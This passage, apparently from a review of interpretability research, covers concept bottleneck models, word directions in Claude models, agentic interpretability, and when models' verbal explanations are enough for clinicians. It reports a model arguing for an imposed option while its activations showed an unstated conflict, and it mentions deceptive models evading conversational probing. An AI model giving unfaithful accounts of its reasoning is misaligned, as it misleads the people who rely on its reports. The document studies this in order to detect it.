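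This model classified 98.1% of a large set of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary network. But it reached only 93.1% before the researchers corrected the concept labels, and their correction uses each review's correct class. The correction sets a concept to zero whenever the concept and the review belong to different classes. A positive review that complains about high prices therefore gets a zero for "overpriced". The value now means something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review", which amounts to building in leakage.

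The concept affects the output. When Sun and colleagues removed "overpriced" from the model, its classification of 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive, and another language model judged that 79% of those reviews did complain about prices. In the researchers' test of faithfulness, crowd workers rated how well texts fitted the concept that those texts activated most. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, against 2.75 for an earlier approach. This shows that the concept names are plausible, but not that the explanations describe the model's computation.

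Writing text is harder, because no list of concepts could cover everything the next word depends on. The second kind of model therefore has a layer of unnamed units alongside the named ones, as hybrid bottleneck models for images do. To stop the unnamed units from duplicating the named concepts, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to detect the concepts in those units, and trained the units to make the classifier fail.

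They tested the result by setting one concept to a high value and checking whether the model wrote about it. With four news topics, such as sport and business, it did so 85% of the time, compared with 52% without the extra training. With the 14 classes of another collection, the figures were 76% and 21%. In both collections, the named units recognised the topic of a text almost equally well with and without the extra training. A unit can therefore detect a concept very well but have little influence on what the model writes.

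The named concepts are still too coarse for a medical expert. A unit for "business news" or "harmful request" can't show why a model recommended a drug, and the reasons would pass through the unnamed units. *Concept Layers* (2025), which proposes a rival design, also criticises these models for being tied to one task and relying on another language model for their concepts.

### Which inner concepts can a model put into words?

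In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, examined the company's finished Claude models instead. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they computed a direction in the activations of a layer. On average over 1,000 texts, a small step in this direction makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. The calculation uses derivatives, as TCAV does, but needs no example pictures, and each direction is already labelled with its word. Comparing an activation with all the directions gives a list of words that the model is inclined to produce, even if it never produces them.

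Some of these unspoken words affect the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the list, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

The next experiment tested more directly what a model can report, and showed that its reports depend on a small part of what it represents. The researchers told the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the inner representation of each concept into a part made up of the word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation, but when the researchers swapped in the same part from another concept, the new word appeared among the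 model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder had this effect in 5% of trials.

The rest of the representation still matters for other tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. A model's report about the language and its choice of words can therefore come from different parts of the same computation.

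They also found that a model can defend a choice it did not make. They first identified which of two options the model preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then made its reply begin with the other one. In 88% of cases, the model then argued for the imposed option. As it did so, the word "BUT" stood out in the list of unspoken words, so the activations showed a conflict that was absent from the written argument.

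However, written reasoning is sometimes part of the model's computation. Suppressing the strongest word directions reduced the model's performance on school mathematics problems much more when it had to answer at once than when it could write out the steps. The researchers take this to mean that the written steps carry intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold in its activations.

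The study shows that some concepts a model can name also play a part in its reasoning, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation includes those concepts. The researchers didn't compare the model's inner concepts with doctors' questions and the model's stated reasons. They say they can't predict which tasks will depend on the word directions, and that some of the lists make no sense to them. Each direction also stands for a single vocabulary entry, so a term like "blue-white veil" would at best appear as separate words. A direction is named "streaks" only because it leads the model to output that word, so a dermatologist would still have to check its concept alignment.

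### Understanding a model through conversation

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models use conversation to teach people about the models' own behaviour. Over several exchanges, a model would infer what the user knows and misunderstands, and offer explanations or exercises without waiting for the right question. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had no such help, but a chess model that taught this way might detect that a player understands sacrifices and struggles with long-term positional play, then design puzzles to suit.

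In the proposed test of success, after the conversation the person predicts what the model will do with new inputs, and the researchers compare the predictions with what it does. The test therefore doesn't rely on the model's honesty or self-knowledge. However, the paper is a position paper, and its examples are hypothetical.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation with a model does not explain it completely. They define a complete explanation as one that would allow someone to prove or test every valid statement about the model. A conversation covers only what comes up in it, so it may miss important behaviour, especially if the model is deceptive. They therefore think methods that inspect the network directly may suit high-stakes, safety-critical uses better. Even a cooperative model has little insight into why it does well on one task and badly on another. They compare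 it to native speakers, who form correct sentences but struggle to teach the rules.

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the result depends on how the conversation goes, which makes it hard to reproduce. Two radiologists could question the same model and end up with different accounts of it. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues suggest ending with a written summary that others can examine, but if the model's explanation is unfaithful, a summary of it will be too.

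A better safeguard is to combine conversation with measurement. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues imagine researchers questioning a model while changing its activations, so that they can compare its answers with the changes they made. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler arrangement in which a chat program passes a user's question to suitable interpretability tools and puts the results into words. A dermatologist could then ask in plain language whether a model relies on rulers and get an answer based on a measurement of the network. That answer could still be wrong if the tool's concept of a ruler is wrong or the chat program misdescribes the result.

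### When are the words enough?

A dermatologist can treat an explanation as advice about the lesion. If it mentions streaks at the lower edge, she can look there, and if she sees them, they count as evidence regardless of how the network reached its diagnosis. In the second study by Chanda and colleagues, explanations helped dermatologists even though the named sign may have played no part in the model's diagnosis. A verbal explanation is enough for this purpose as long as she makes the decision and has the time and ability to check each stated reason herself. Explanations are less useful when they name signs that experts can't identify reliably, such as structureless brown areas.

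A model's written explanations aren't enough if a doctor wants to know what it will do with the next patient, or whether it relies on something it shouldn't, like surgical ink. A good explanation of one case is weak evidence even about similar cases, since *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) finds that models reason inconsistently across them. Asking the model whether it used the ink only produces another explanation. A more direct test is to remove the ink from the photograph, or a fact from the patient's notes, and see whether the model's answer changes. This requires no access to the activations, so even here an expert doesn't always need inner concepts.

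Inner concepts become necessary when editing the input can't settle the question. Nobody can cleanly remove a patient's age from a brain scan or edit out a factor they haven't thought of, though a search of the activations may reveal such a factor. Someone who wants to correct the model's concept of streaks, rather than one answer, also has to find where the network represents it. In these cases, the concept's meaning and its effect on the answer need the same checks as in an image classifier, and the model's own explanation can at most suggest where to start.
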